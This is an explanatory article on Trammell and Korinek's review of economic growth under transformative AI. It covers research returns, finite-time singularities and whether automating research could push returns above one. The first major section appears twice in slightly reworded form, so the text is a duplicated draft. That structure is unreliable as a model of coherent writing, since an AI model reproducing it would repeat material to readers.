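# Trammell and Korinek on automated research and finite-time growth singularities

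## The research equation and what a finite-time singularity means

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as its main source, and people have so far done most of the research that produces it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys what growth models imply if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over research, ordinary production, or both. Depending on a few parameters, growth in these models can settle at a higher rate, accelerate forever, or carry output to infinity at a definite date. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued the review in October 2020, and Trammell and Korinek reworked it in 2023 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization. They released a shorter revision in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the review in 2026. The 2023 version sets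 out the mathematics of research most fully.

### Why lasting growth needs new technology

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in the United States and the United Kingdom, output per person had grown at a roughly constant average rate over long periods, and wages had taken a roughly constant share of output. Other industrial countries showed the same pattern, and growth theorists came to build models that reproduce both of these "Kaldor facts". Trammell and Korinek accept the facts but think they hold only for a particular era. Worldwide, output per person has grown faster and faster since 1500, as one country after another industrialized. Plenty of standard models allow explosive growth, and Trammell and Korinek think economists have neglected it because they habitually work only with models that reproduce the Kaldor facts.

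It may not be obvious why technology has to come into this at all. Why couldn't a country grow just by building more machines? Suppose an economy makes a single good, in quantity Y, from capital K (machines, buildings) and labor L. Technology, A, multiplies what each worker can do, so the effective labor input is A·L. A standard way to combine the two inputs is

Y = [K^ρ + (A·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where the substitution parameter ρ, which is at most 1, measures how well capital replaces labor. Below 0 the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Take ρ = −1 and hold A·L at 100. With 100 units of capital the economy produces 50, with 900 it produces 90, and with 9,900 it produces 99. No amount of capital gets it to 100. Above 0 the inputs are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one can drive output by itself. At ρ = 1 they simply add up.

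In the borderline Cobb-Douglas case, ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α·(A·L)^(1−α), where α is the share of production tasks that capital performs. More capital then always raises output, but growth from capital alone falls towards zero.

So accumulation can sustain growth only if ρ is above 0, but then the owners of capital would end up with nearly all income, contrary to the second Kaldor fact. Trammell and Korinek also note that estimates of ρ from many settings are substantially negative. The remaining source of sustained growth is A. If A grows steadily and people save enough for capital to keep pace with A·L, output per person grows at the same rate as A and the wage share stays constant.

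### The idea production function

Growth in A needs an explanation of its own, and the usual one is an equation for the output of research:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·N^λ

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. N is the research input, for now the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ, the returns to research effort, measures how research output changes with the number of people doing research at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. With λ = 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another enough that doubling their number more than doubles output.

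The exponent φ, research feedback, describes how the existing stock of technology affects the creation of new technology. Computers and microscopes make research easier, which raises φ. Earlier researchers took the easy discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out", and this lowers φ. When φ is between 0 and 1, existing technology helps on balance, but each addition helps less. When φ is negative, fishing out outweighs this help, and the same team produces less new technology each year than the year before.

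Living standards depend on proportional growth, so divide both sides by A and write g for the growth rate of technology:

g = θ·A^(φ−1)·N^λ

The dividing line is now φ = 1, the only value at which a fixed number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Even at φ = 0.8, where old technology helps new research, the growth rate falls because each year's discoveries have to be bigger to amount to the same percentage.

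Paul Romer's influential model of 1990 sat on that line, with growth proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this. Research effort had risen enormously and growth had not. Jones kept the rest of Romer's model and let φ fall below 1. Suppose the number of researchers then grows at a constant rate n. For g to hold steady, the two moving terms on the right must cancel. The first, A^(φ−1), changes at the rate (φ−1)·g, and the second, N^λ, at the rate λ·n. Hence

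(φ−1)·g + λ·n = 0, which gives g = [λ/(1−φ)]·n = r·n

The returns to research are r = λ/(1−φ), meaning that a sustained 1% rise in research input eventually raises technology by r%. The steady path is stable. If technology gets ahead of it, further progress becomes harder and growth slows until the path catches up.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. If a government doubles its research staff once and then lets it grow as before, growth speeds up for some years and then drifts back to r·n, but the level of technology is permanently higher than it would have been.

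### How far below 1?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model. They measured technology by US total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. That spending is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

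In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

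With λ set to 1, research productivity equals θ·A^(φ−1), so it falls by (1−φ) percent for each percent that technology advances. It fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by about 1.5% a year, so 1−φ is a little above 3. Trammell and Korinek give the estimate as φ = −2.1, so r is 1/3.1, or about one third.

The second digit of the estimate of r is not very reliable. The 2017 working paper gives 3.4 for 1−φ, while the figure of −2.1 for φ implies 3.1. College wages are also a doubtful deflator, since the average talent of graduates may have fallen as more people went to college. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) reran the calculation with two other deflators in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* and got 2.5 and 2.6, which would make r about 0.4. The calculation also assumes λ = 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate is of the ratio r, so it cannot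 show whether λ and 1−φ are both high or both low. Heavy fishing out with little duplicated work would produce much the same data as mild fishing out with a lot of duplicated work.

A more basic objection is that the aggregate could mislead. Perhaps the economy keeps adding new products and the extra researchers spread out over them, while research on any one product is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues spent most of their paper on this possibility, looking at computer chips, crops, diseases and individual firms. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. One of their two measures for cotton yields was nearly the only exception. The rate of decline differs a great deal between industries, and so does r, but the evidence that φ has been below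 1 for human research in general looks solid.

If r is one third, technology growth slows sharply once the number of researchers stops growing. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year over the period, and a third of that is about 1.4%, close to actual US technology growth. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year. If the number stayed fixed, with φ = −2.1 and technology initially growing by 2% a year, the growth rate would halve in about 16 years and be below 0.3% after a century. Technology would not quite have doubled by then, whereas steady 2% growth would have multiplied it by more than seven.

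### Two kinds of explosion

At φ = 1 and above, the steady state that Jones derived no longer exists. When φ = 1, the A term drops out of the equation for g, leaving g = θ·N^λ. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion. They call it a Type II growth explosion when output becomes infinite at a finite date. Both names come from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, and growth of this shape is called hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek mostly avoid the word "singularity" because writers on the subject use it in several senses.

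When φ is above 1, a fixed number of researchers is enough for Type II. In the review's example, φ = 2 and the other terms are scaled so that the growth rate equals the level of technology (g = A). If technology doubles in the first period, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half a period, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 periods, so technology becomes infinite at t = 2.

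If technology improves only labor, machines eventually become the scarce input, and output can then grow no faster than saving adds to the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek therefore add the condition that technology that makes capital more productive improves in a similar way, so that output can follow technology to a singularity.

The example is one case of a general rule. Let the growth rate depend on the level of technology as

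g = c·A^ψ

where c is a constant and ψ sums up all the ways in which better technology speeds or slows its own growth. With a fixed research staff, ψ is just φ−1. Since A grows at rate g, A^ψ grows at rate ψ·g, and so does g itself. That means dg/dt = ψ·g², or, put more usefully, that 1/g falls by the constant amount ψ every year. Starting from an initial growth rate g0,

1/g = 1/g0 − ψ·t

If ψ is negative, 1/g rises forever and growth fades, which is the fixed-staff case above. If ψ is positive, 1/g reaches zero, and g becomes infinite, after

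1/(ψ·g0) years

In the example with φ = 2, ψ is 1 and the initial growth rate is 0.5 per period, so the formula again gives 2.

The date depends on the initial growth rate as much as on ψ. With ψ = 0.5, an economy whose technology grows by 2% a year is 100 years from the singularity. One that already grows by 20% a year is 10 years from it. The two cases lie on the same path, the second being the first after 90 years:

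| Years from start | Growth rate per year | Level of technology (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |

A model can therefore have a finite-time singularity and still produce several decades of growth that doesn't look very strange. Halfway to the singularity, growth has reached 4%. A Type I path whose growth rate starts at 2% and itself grows by 1% a year would have reached 3.3% by then, and I doubt anyone could tell the two paths apart in noisy data.

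## The research equation and what a finite-time singularity means

Economists who study long-run growth treat new technology as its main source, and people have so far done most of the research that produces it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys what growth models imply if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over research, ordinary production, or both. Depending on a few parameters, growth in these models can settle at a higher rate, accelerate forever, or drive output to infinity at a definite date. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued the review in October 2020, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) revised it for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization. A shorter revision followed in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the review in 2026. The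 2023 version sets out the mathematics of research most fully.

### Why lasting growth needs new technology

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in the United States and the United Kingdom, output per person had grown at a roughly constant average rate over long periods and wages had taken a roughly constant share of output. Other industrial countries showed the same pattern, and growth theorists came to build their models to reproduce both "Kaldor facts". Trammell and Korinek accept these facts but think they hold only for a particular era. Global growth in output per person has sped up since 1500, as one country after another industrialized. Many standard models allow explosive growth, and Trammell and Korinek attribute its neglect to economists' habit of working only with models that reproduce the Kaldor facts.

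It may not be obvious why technology has to come into this at all. Why couldn't a country grow just by building more machines? Suppose an economy makes a single good, in quantity Y, from capital K (machines, buildings) and labor L. Technology, A, multiplies what each worker can do, so the effective labor input is A·L. A standard way to combine the two inputs is

Y = [K^ρ + (A·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where the substitution parameter ρ, which is at most 1, measures how well capital replaces labor. Below 0 the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Take ρ = −1 and hold A·L at 100. With 100 units of capital the economy produces 50, with 900 it produces 90, and with 9,900 it produces 99. No amount of capital gets it to 100. Above 0 the inputs are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one can drive output by itself. At ρ = 1 they simply add up.

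In the borderline Cobb-Douglas case, ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α·(A·L)^(1−α), where α is the share of production tasks that capital performs. More capital then always raises output, but growth from capital alone falls towards zero.

So accumulation can sustain growth only if ρ is above 0, but then the owners of capital would end up with nearly all income, contrary to the second Kaldor fact. Trammell and Korinek also note that estimates of ρ from many settings are substantially negative. The remaining source of growth is A. If A grows steadily and people save enough for capital to keep pace with A·L, output per person grows at the same rate as A and the wage share stays constant.

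### The idea production function

Growth in A needs an explanation of its own, and the usual one is an equation for the output of research:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·N^λ

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. N is the research input, for now the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ, the returns to research effort, measures how much research output rises when more people do research at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. With λ = 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another enough that doubling their number more than doubles output.

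The exponent φ, research feedback, describes how the existing stock of technology affects the production of new technology. Computers and microscopes make research easier, which raises φ. Earlier researchers took the easy discoveries first, an effect economists call "fishing out", which lowers φ. When φ is between 0 and 1, existing technology helps research on balance, but each addition helps less than the last. When φ is negative, fishing out outweighs the help from existing technology, and the same team produces less new technology each year than the year before.

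Living standards depend on proportional growth, so divide both sides by A and write g for the growth rate of technology:

g = θ·A^(φ−1)·N^λ

The dividing line is now φ = 1, the only value at which a fixed number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Even at φ = 0.8, where old technology helps new research, the growth rate falls because each year's discoveries have to be bigger to amount to the same percentage.

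Paul Romer's influential model of 1990 sat on that line, with growth proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this. Research effort had risen enormously and growth had not. Jones modified Romer's model, letting φ fall below 1. Suppose the number of researchers then grows at a constant rate n. For g to hold steady, the two moving terms on the right must cancel. The first, A^(φ−1), changes at the rate (φ−1)·g, and the second, N^λ, at the rate λ·n. Hence

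(φ−1)·g + λ·n = 0, which gives g = [λ/(1−φ)]·n = r·n

The ratio r = λ/(1−φ) is the returns to research, the percentage rise in technology that a sustained 1% rise in research input eventually produces. The steady path is stable because if technology gets ahead of it, further progress becomes harder and growth slows for a while.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. If a government doubles its research staff once and then lets it grow as before, technology grows faster for some years before its growth rate drifts back to r·n. The level of technology stays permanently higher than it would have been.

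### How far below 1?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, addressed the question by measuring research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model. They measured technology by US total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. That spending is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

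In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that US research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower technology growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

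With λ set to 1, research productivity equals θ·A^(φ−1), so it falls by about (1−φ) percent for each 1% that technology grows. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by about 1.5% a year, so 1−φ is a little above 3. Trammell and Korinek give the estimate as φ = −2.1, which makes r equal to 1/3.1, or about one third.

The second digit of the estimate of r is uncertain. The 2017 working paper gives 3.4 for 1−φ, whereas φ = −2.1 implies 3.1. College wages are also a questionable deflator, since the average talent of graduates may have fallen as more people went to college. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, repeated the calculation with two other deflators and got 2.5 and 2.6 for 1−φ, which would make r about 0.4. The calculation also assumes that λ = 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate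 is of the ratio r, so it cannot show whether λ and 1−φ are both high or both low. Heavy fishing out with little duplicated work would produce much the same data as mild fishing out with a lot of duplicated work.

A more basic objection is that the aggregate could mislead. Perhaps the economy keeps adding new products, the extra researchers spread out over them, and research on any one product is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues spent most of their paper on this question, looking at computer chips, crops, diseases and individual firms. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. The only exception in their summary of results was one of their two measures for cotton yields, which went the other way. The rate of decline, and with it r, differs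 a lot between industries, but the evidence that φ has been below 1 for human research in general looks solid.

If r is one third, technology growth will slow greatly if the number of researchers stops growing. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year over the period, and a third of that is about 1.4%, close to the actual growth in US technology. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year. If the number is fixed, φ = −2.1 and technology initially grows by 2% a year, the growth rate halves in about 16 years and is below 0.3% after a century. Technology nearly doubles over that century, whereas steady 2% growth would multiply it by more than seven.

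### Two kinds of explosion

When φ is 1 or more, the steady state that Jones derived no longer exists. At φ = 1, the A term drops out of the equation for g, leaving g = θ·N^λ. If the number of researchers keeps growing, the growth rate then rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Both terms come from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, and economists call growth of this shape hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek mostly avoid the word "singularity" because writers on the subject use it in several senses.

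When φ is above 1, a fixed number of researchers is enough for Type II growth. The example in the review has φ = 2, with the other terms scaled so that g = A, meaning the growth rate equals the level of technology. If technology doubles in the first period, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half a period, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 periods, so technology becomes infinite at t = 2.

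If technology improves only labor, machines eventually become the scarce input, and output can then grow no faster than saving increases the stock of machines. For output to follow the growth in technology, Trammell and Korinek therefore also require the technology that makes capital more productive to improve in a similar way.

The example is one case of a general rule. Let the growth rate depend on the level of technology as

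g = c·A^ψ

where c is a constant and ψ sums up all the ways in which better technology speeds or slows its own growth. With a fixed research staff, ψ is just φ−1. Since A grows at rate g, A^ψ grows at rate ψ·g, and so does g itself. That means dg/dt = ψ·g², or, put more usefully, that 1/g falls by the constant amount ψ every year. Starting from an initial growth rate g0,

1/g = 1/g0 − ψ·t

If ψ is negative, 1/g rises forever and growth fades, as it did with a fixed staff and φ = −2.1. If ψ is positive, 1/g reaches zero, and g becomes infinite, after

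1/(ψ·g0) years

In the example with φ = 2, ψ is 1 and the initial growth rate is 0.5 per period, so the formula again gives 2.

The date depends on the initial growth rate as much as on ψ. With ψ = 0.5, an economy whose technology grows by 2% a year is 100 years from the singularity. One that already grows by 20% a year is 10 years from it. The two cases lie on the same path, the second being the first after 90 years:

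| Years from start | Growth rate per year | Level of technology (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |

A model can therefore have a finite-time singularity and still produce several decades of growth that doesn't look very strange. Halfway to the singularity, growth has reached 4%. On a Type I path where the growth rate starts at 2% and itself rises by 1% a year, growth would have reached 3.3% by then, and the two paths would probably be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

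Trammell and Korinek do not think output could really become infinite. They write that basic physics suggests this is impossible, and that the same is true of exponential growth that never ends. They read a Type II explosion as a path an economy might follow for some time, until land, energy or some other input that has not recently limited growth begins to do so. Where that limit lies may then matter more than the date of the singularity. On the path in the table, a limit that binds once technology has risen a hundredfold would end the acceleration in year 90, when growth is 20% a year and the singularity is still ten years away.

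## Replacing researchers with capital

An economy can enlarge its research staff only by drawing people from other work or waiting for the population to grow, but it can build more machines from its own output. If machines could do research, the research input could grow with output instead of with population. Trammell and Korinek trace the idea to the economist Zvi Griliches, who wrote in 1957 about "inventing a method of invention".

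Economists have mostly modeled AI as automating ordinary production rather than research, partly because earlier waves of automation mainly affected low-skilled work. Large language models may break that pattern. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cite Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), who compared 11 groups of jobs and found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed to these models.

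### From technology to capital and back

To isolate the effect of automating research, Trammell and Korinek follow Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and assume that people alone make goods:

Y = A·(1−S)·L

Here S is the share of people who work in research, which stays constant. Machines do nothing but research. The research input N, until now a head count, becomes a combination of capital and research labor:

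N = [K^ρ + (D·S·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for combining machines and workers in production, but ρ now measures how well machines replace researchers. D, the effectiveness of each researcher, is constant for now. The growth rate of technology is still g = θ·A^(φ−1)·N^λ.

People save a constant fraction of output and turn it into new research machines. Better technology raises output, higher output leads to more machines, and the machines produce better technology. On a path of steady growth, capital K and output both grow at rate g + n, where n is the population growth rate. If the population is constant, K grows in proportion to A. A can therefore replace K in the equation for g, which again has the form g = c·A^ψ. As before, there is a singularity if ψ is above 0.

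### Three cases

Suppose first that ρ is below 0, so that machines and researchers are gross complements. As machines accumulate, researchers become the scarce input, so N becomes proportional to their number and ψ = φ−1. A singularity then requires φ above 1, as it would if people did all the research. Similarly, a laboratory with only one person who can choose the experiments would be limited by that person, however many robots it had.

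In the Cobb-Douglas case, N = K^a·(S·L)^(1−a), where a is the share of research tasks that machines perform. Substituting A for K gives

g ∝ A^(φ−1)·K^(a·λ) ∝ A^(φ−1+a·λ)

so a singularity requires a·λ to exceed 1−φ. For φ below 1, that is the same as a·r above 1. If r were 2, machines would have to do more than half of research tasks. If r is 1 or less, no share is enough.

When ρ is above 0, the more plentiful input dominates, and in the long run that is capital. N becomes proportional to K, and ψ = φ−1+λ. A singularity now requires r above 1, or equivalently φ above 1−λ. Full automation falls under this case, since machines that can do everything a researcher does add to the number of researchers (ρ = 1). The condition is the same whether machines are perfect substitutes for researchers or only slightly more substitutable than under Cobb-Douglas.

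The 2023 version misprints the exponent here as 1−φ+λ. That expression is positive for every φ below 1, so a reader who used it would predict a singularity no matter how severe the fishing out. Trammell and Korinek state the correct condition, φ > 1−λ.

If ψ is below 0, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. With gross substitutes, the research input grows at the rate of capital, g + n, and technology grows at r times that rate, so g = r·(g + n), which gives g = r·n/(1−r). The same steps give the Cobb-Douglas rate.

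| Machines and researchers | ψ | Singularity if (for φ below 1 in the last two rows) | Steady growth if ψ is below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross complements (ρ below 0) | φ−1 | φ is above 1 | r·n |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | φ−1+a·λ | a·r is above 1 | r·n/(1−a·r) |
| Gross substitutes (ρ above 0), including full automation | φ−1+λ | r is above 1 | r·n/(1−r) |

If ψ is exactly 0, a constant population gives constant exponential growth and a growing one gives a Type I explosion.

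Trammell and Korinek apply the same algebra to "recursive self-improvement", the idea that an intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent, and so better at improving itself. Here A stands for intelligence. If the rate of improvement depends on both intelligence and a capital stock that grows with it, a finite-time singularity requires r above 1. If the rate depends on intelligence alone, it requires φ above 1, which is a stricter condition.

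### Capital lags behind output

Replacing K with A was a shortcut. The capital stock is what people have saved out of past output, and when output accelerates, past output is small compared with present output. Capital therefore falls behind output. Could this lag prevent the singularity?

To find out, take full automation with a constant population, ignore the wear and tear of machines, and try a path on which technology becomes infinite at a date t*:

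A ~ (t*−t)^(−p)

Capital is the accumulated sum of savings, which are proportional to A, so it has an exponent smaller by one:

K ~ (t*−t)^(−(p−1))

Now put both into the research equation, dA/dt ∝ A^φ·K^λ. The left side goes as (t*−t)^(−(p+1)) and the right side as (t*−t)^(−(p·φ+(p−1)·λ)). The exponents match if

p + 1 = p·φ + (p−1)·λ, which gives p = (1+λ)/(φ+λ−1)

The path exists only if p is positive, which requires φ+λ > 1. This is the same condition as r > 1, so the lag does not affect whether a singularity occurs.

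The lag does change the speed. On this path technology grows at rate g = p/(t*−t), so the singularity is p/g years away, or (1+λ)/(ψ·g). This is 1+λ times as long as the shortcut's estimate of 1/(ψ·g). With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7, for example, ψ is 0.2 and r is about 1.7. If technology is growing by 5% a year, the singularity is 150 years away, compared with 100 years under the shortcut, and capital is growing by 4.3% a year. An economy that starts with a different ratio between the two growth rates converges to this path.

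For the Cobb-Douglas case the calculation is the same with a·λ in place of λ.

### Automating research one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones build the research input from tasks, such as sequencing genomes, ordering supplies or analyzing data. Machines can do some of these, and people have to do the rest. The tasks are gross complements, so progress depends on the slowest tasks. Aghion and colleagues also set λ to 1.

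Let h be the fraction of tasks left to people. When machines take over more tasks, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. If capital is plentiful, this has the same effect as a rise in D, where D = h^((1−ρ)/ρ). When ρ = −1, D = 1/h², so halving the number of human tasks quadruples effective research labor, because each remaining task has twice as many people and half as many tasks are left to slow the research.

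If automation stops there, it works like a one-time increase in research staff, raising the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. With r = 1/3, the level ends up about 1.6 times as high (4^(1/3)).

Automation could instead continue, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. D then grows at a constant rate g_D, and the steady growth rate of technology becomes

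g = r·(g_D + n)

Technology can now grow steadily with a constant number of researchers. Growth does not explode, even though the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100%.

This formula works only if capital grows faster than effective research labor. Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote that this requirement is met if, for example, φ is above 0. The requirement can easily fail if r is as low as one third. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by setting the growth rate of technology to the lower of two rates, r·(g_D + n) if researchers are the scarce input and r·n/(1−r) if machines are. With r = 1/3 and a population growing by 1% a year, the second rate is 0.5%. Automation that makes researchers 0.2% more effective each year (g_D = 0.2%) raises the growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.4%. But once g_D passes 0.5%, faster automation adds nothing to long-run growth, because there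 are too few machines to do the automated tasks.

The second of four examples of singularities that Aghion and colleagues give is full automation of research, for which their equation is

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Trammell and Korinek show that technology becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above 0. This is the same as the condition that r is above 1 when λ = 1. If λ were 0.5, φ would have to be above 0.5.

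Their proof handles the lag differently. In convenient units, the product of the growth rates of technology and capital is A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate g must satisfy g² > A^φ. Then g is greater than A^(φ/2), which is enough for a singularity. The exponent φ/2 is exact, because on the path derived above g is proportional to A^(ψ/(1+λ)), which equals A^(φ/2) when λ = 1.

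In this model, when φ is between 0 and 1, growth stays steady as long as people still do even a small, shrinking share of the research, but explodes once the last tasks are automated.

Why do Aghion and colleagues not start from gross substitutes? Their reason is that researchers would then not be a necessary input, and ordinary accumulation of capital would give explosive growth without any automation at all. They call ρ below 0 "the natural case to consider". Trammell and Korinek, in the conclusion of the 2023 version, treat this as an example of a widespread norm among economists of focusing on models in which long-run growth is roughly constant. (Their quotation of the passage has "gross substitutes" as the natural case, which reverses its meaning. The published chapter also had a misprint there, ρ < 1 for ρ < 0, which Charles Jones later corrected in an annotated copy.)

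The reply seems fair, since explosive growth in a model is not in itself evidence that the model is wrong. Aghion and colleagues could answer that researchers have been necessary so far, but that is evidence about past machines, not AI. Their reason for leaving out gross substitutes, which is to avoid explosive growth, also depends on the value of r. If r is one third, gross substitutes do not produce explosive growth in this model.

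### If returns to research are one third

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek apply the estimate r = 1/3 to the condition for automated research. This is well below the threshold of 1, so even full automation of research produces no singularity. The steady growth rate of technology rises from r·n to r·n/(1−r), or from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population is constant, growth still fades towards zero. In this model, only people make goods, including the machines, so population size still limits growth even after people have left research altogether.

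Trammell and Korinek expect a temporary surge on the way to the new steady rate as capital flows into research, unless an automated researcher needs a very large amount of capital. They take Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second, and suppose that AI software becomes as capable and efficient as the brain. The Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human researchers.

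Newer counts are higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and gives a total equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in January 2026. One H100 performs about 10^15 computations per second, so this would be more than 15 million virtual researchers if software could match a researcher at that speed, though most of these chips do other work. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, the total would be close to 40 million by January 2027. The number of human researchers has never grown nearly that fast.

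Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, so Trammell and Korinek think research effort could rise a great deal before a shortage of people to build chips limits it.

Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year when such a surge raises the research input tenfold, and the input then returns to its old growth rate. With λ = 1, technology growth jumps to 20%, but half of the extra growth disappears in less than two years. With λ = 0.5, it jumps only to about 6%, and half of the extra growth remains after nine years. In both cases, technology ends up about 2.2 times as high as it would have been, as long as r is one third. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues therefore helps predict how large the gain would eventually be, but not how suddenly it would come.

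That calculation leaves out the feedback through capital. If people permanently invest ten times as large a share of output in research machines, the better technology also raises output, and so the amount they invest. The eventual gain is then 10^(r/(1−r)), or about 3.2-fold, equivalent to nearly six decades of growth at 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that a surge of that size might also have lasting effects of another kind, because it would hasten the arrival of machines that could take over ordinary production as well.

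Trammell and Korinek changed their overall verdict on automated research between the two versions. In the 2023 abstract they described AI that lets capital "self-replicate" in production and "self-improve" through research, with self-improvement speeding up growth further. They concluded from the literature that sufficiently advanced AI was likely to do both. In the 2025 abstract they write that automating research would accelerate the transformation "but may not produce it in isolation". The condition for a singularity is the same in both versions. In 2023 they reported the estimate of φ when discussing human research but did not compare it with the condition for automated research.

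In 2025, Trammell and Korinek think automating research alone is more likely than automating production alone to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to produce more explosive growth than automating production alone could. The outcome depends largely on whether r is still one third when machines do the research.

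## Whether automated research would pass the threshold

The estimate r = 1/3 comes from decades in which people did nearly all the research. For automated research to produce a singularity by itself, r would have to more than triple, to above 1. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why it might. Machines may do research differently from people, and the fields that improve machines have had higher returns to research than the economy as a whole.

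### How machines could raise r

Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, through speech and writing. Doubling a research staff adds brains without making any of them bigger, whereas an AI company can put twice as much computing power into a single system. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ may therefore be higher for machines, perhaps above 1. They compare human research to a world in which everyone has to live on a separate farm. An economist there would underestimate the benefits of a larger population, because people could never gather in laboratories or cities.

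Whether a higher λ would raise r above 1 depends on how r = 1/3 splits into λ and 1−φ, which cannot be determined from the data of Bloom and colleagues. If human researchers have λ = 0.3 and 1−φ = 0.9, machines that avoided all duplicated work (λ = 1) would raise r to 1.1. But if human researchers already have λ = 1, then 1−φ is 3, and machines would need a λ above 3, meaning that doubling the research input would produce more than eight times as much research. Trammell and Korinek offer analogies for a higher λ but do not measure it.

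Machines could also raise φ. Trammell and Korinek cite *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019), in which the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl treat research as a search for useful combinations of existing ideas. A stock of 1,000 ideas contains about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion sets of four. People can consider only small combinations at once, which may be part of why ideas get harder to find. If so, research by large AI models that could handle bigger combinations would slow down less as technology advances. This result is theoretical. Aghion and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work as showing faster growth during a transition, which doesn't require r to be above 1.

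Aghion and colleagues distinguish two causes of a low φ. One is the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. An AI that can absorb far more than a person may escape this. The other is fishing out, which they expect to limit machines too, because a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". If λ is 1, removing the burden of knowledge could bring r above 1 only if that burden accounts for more than two thirds of 1−φ.

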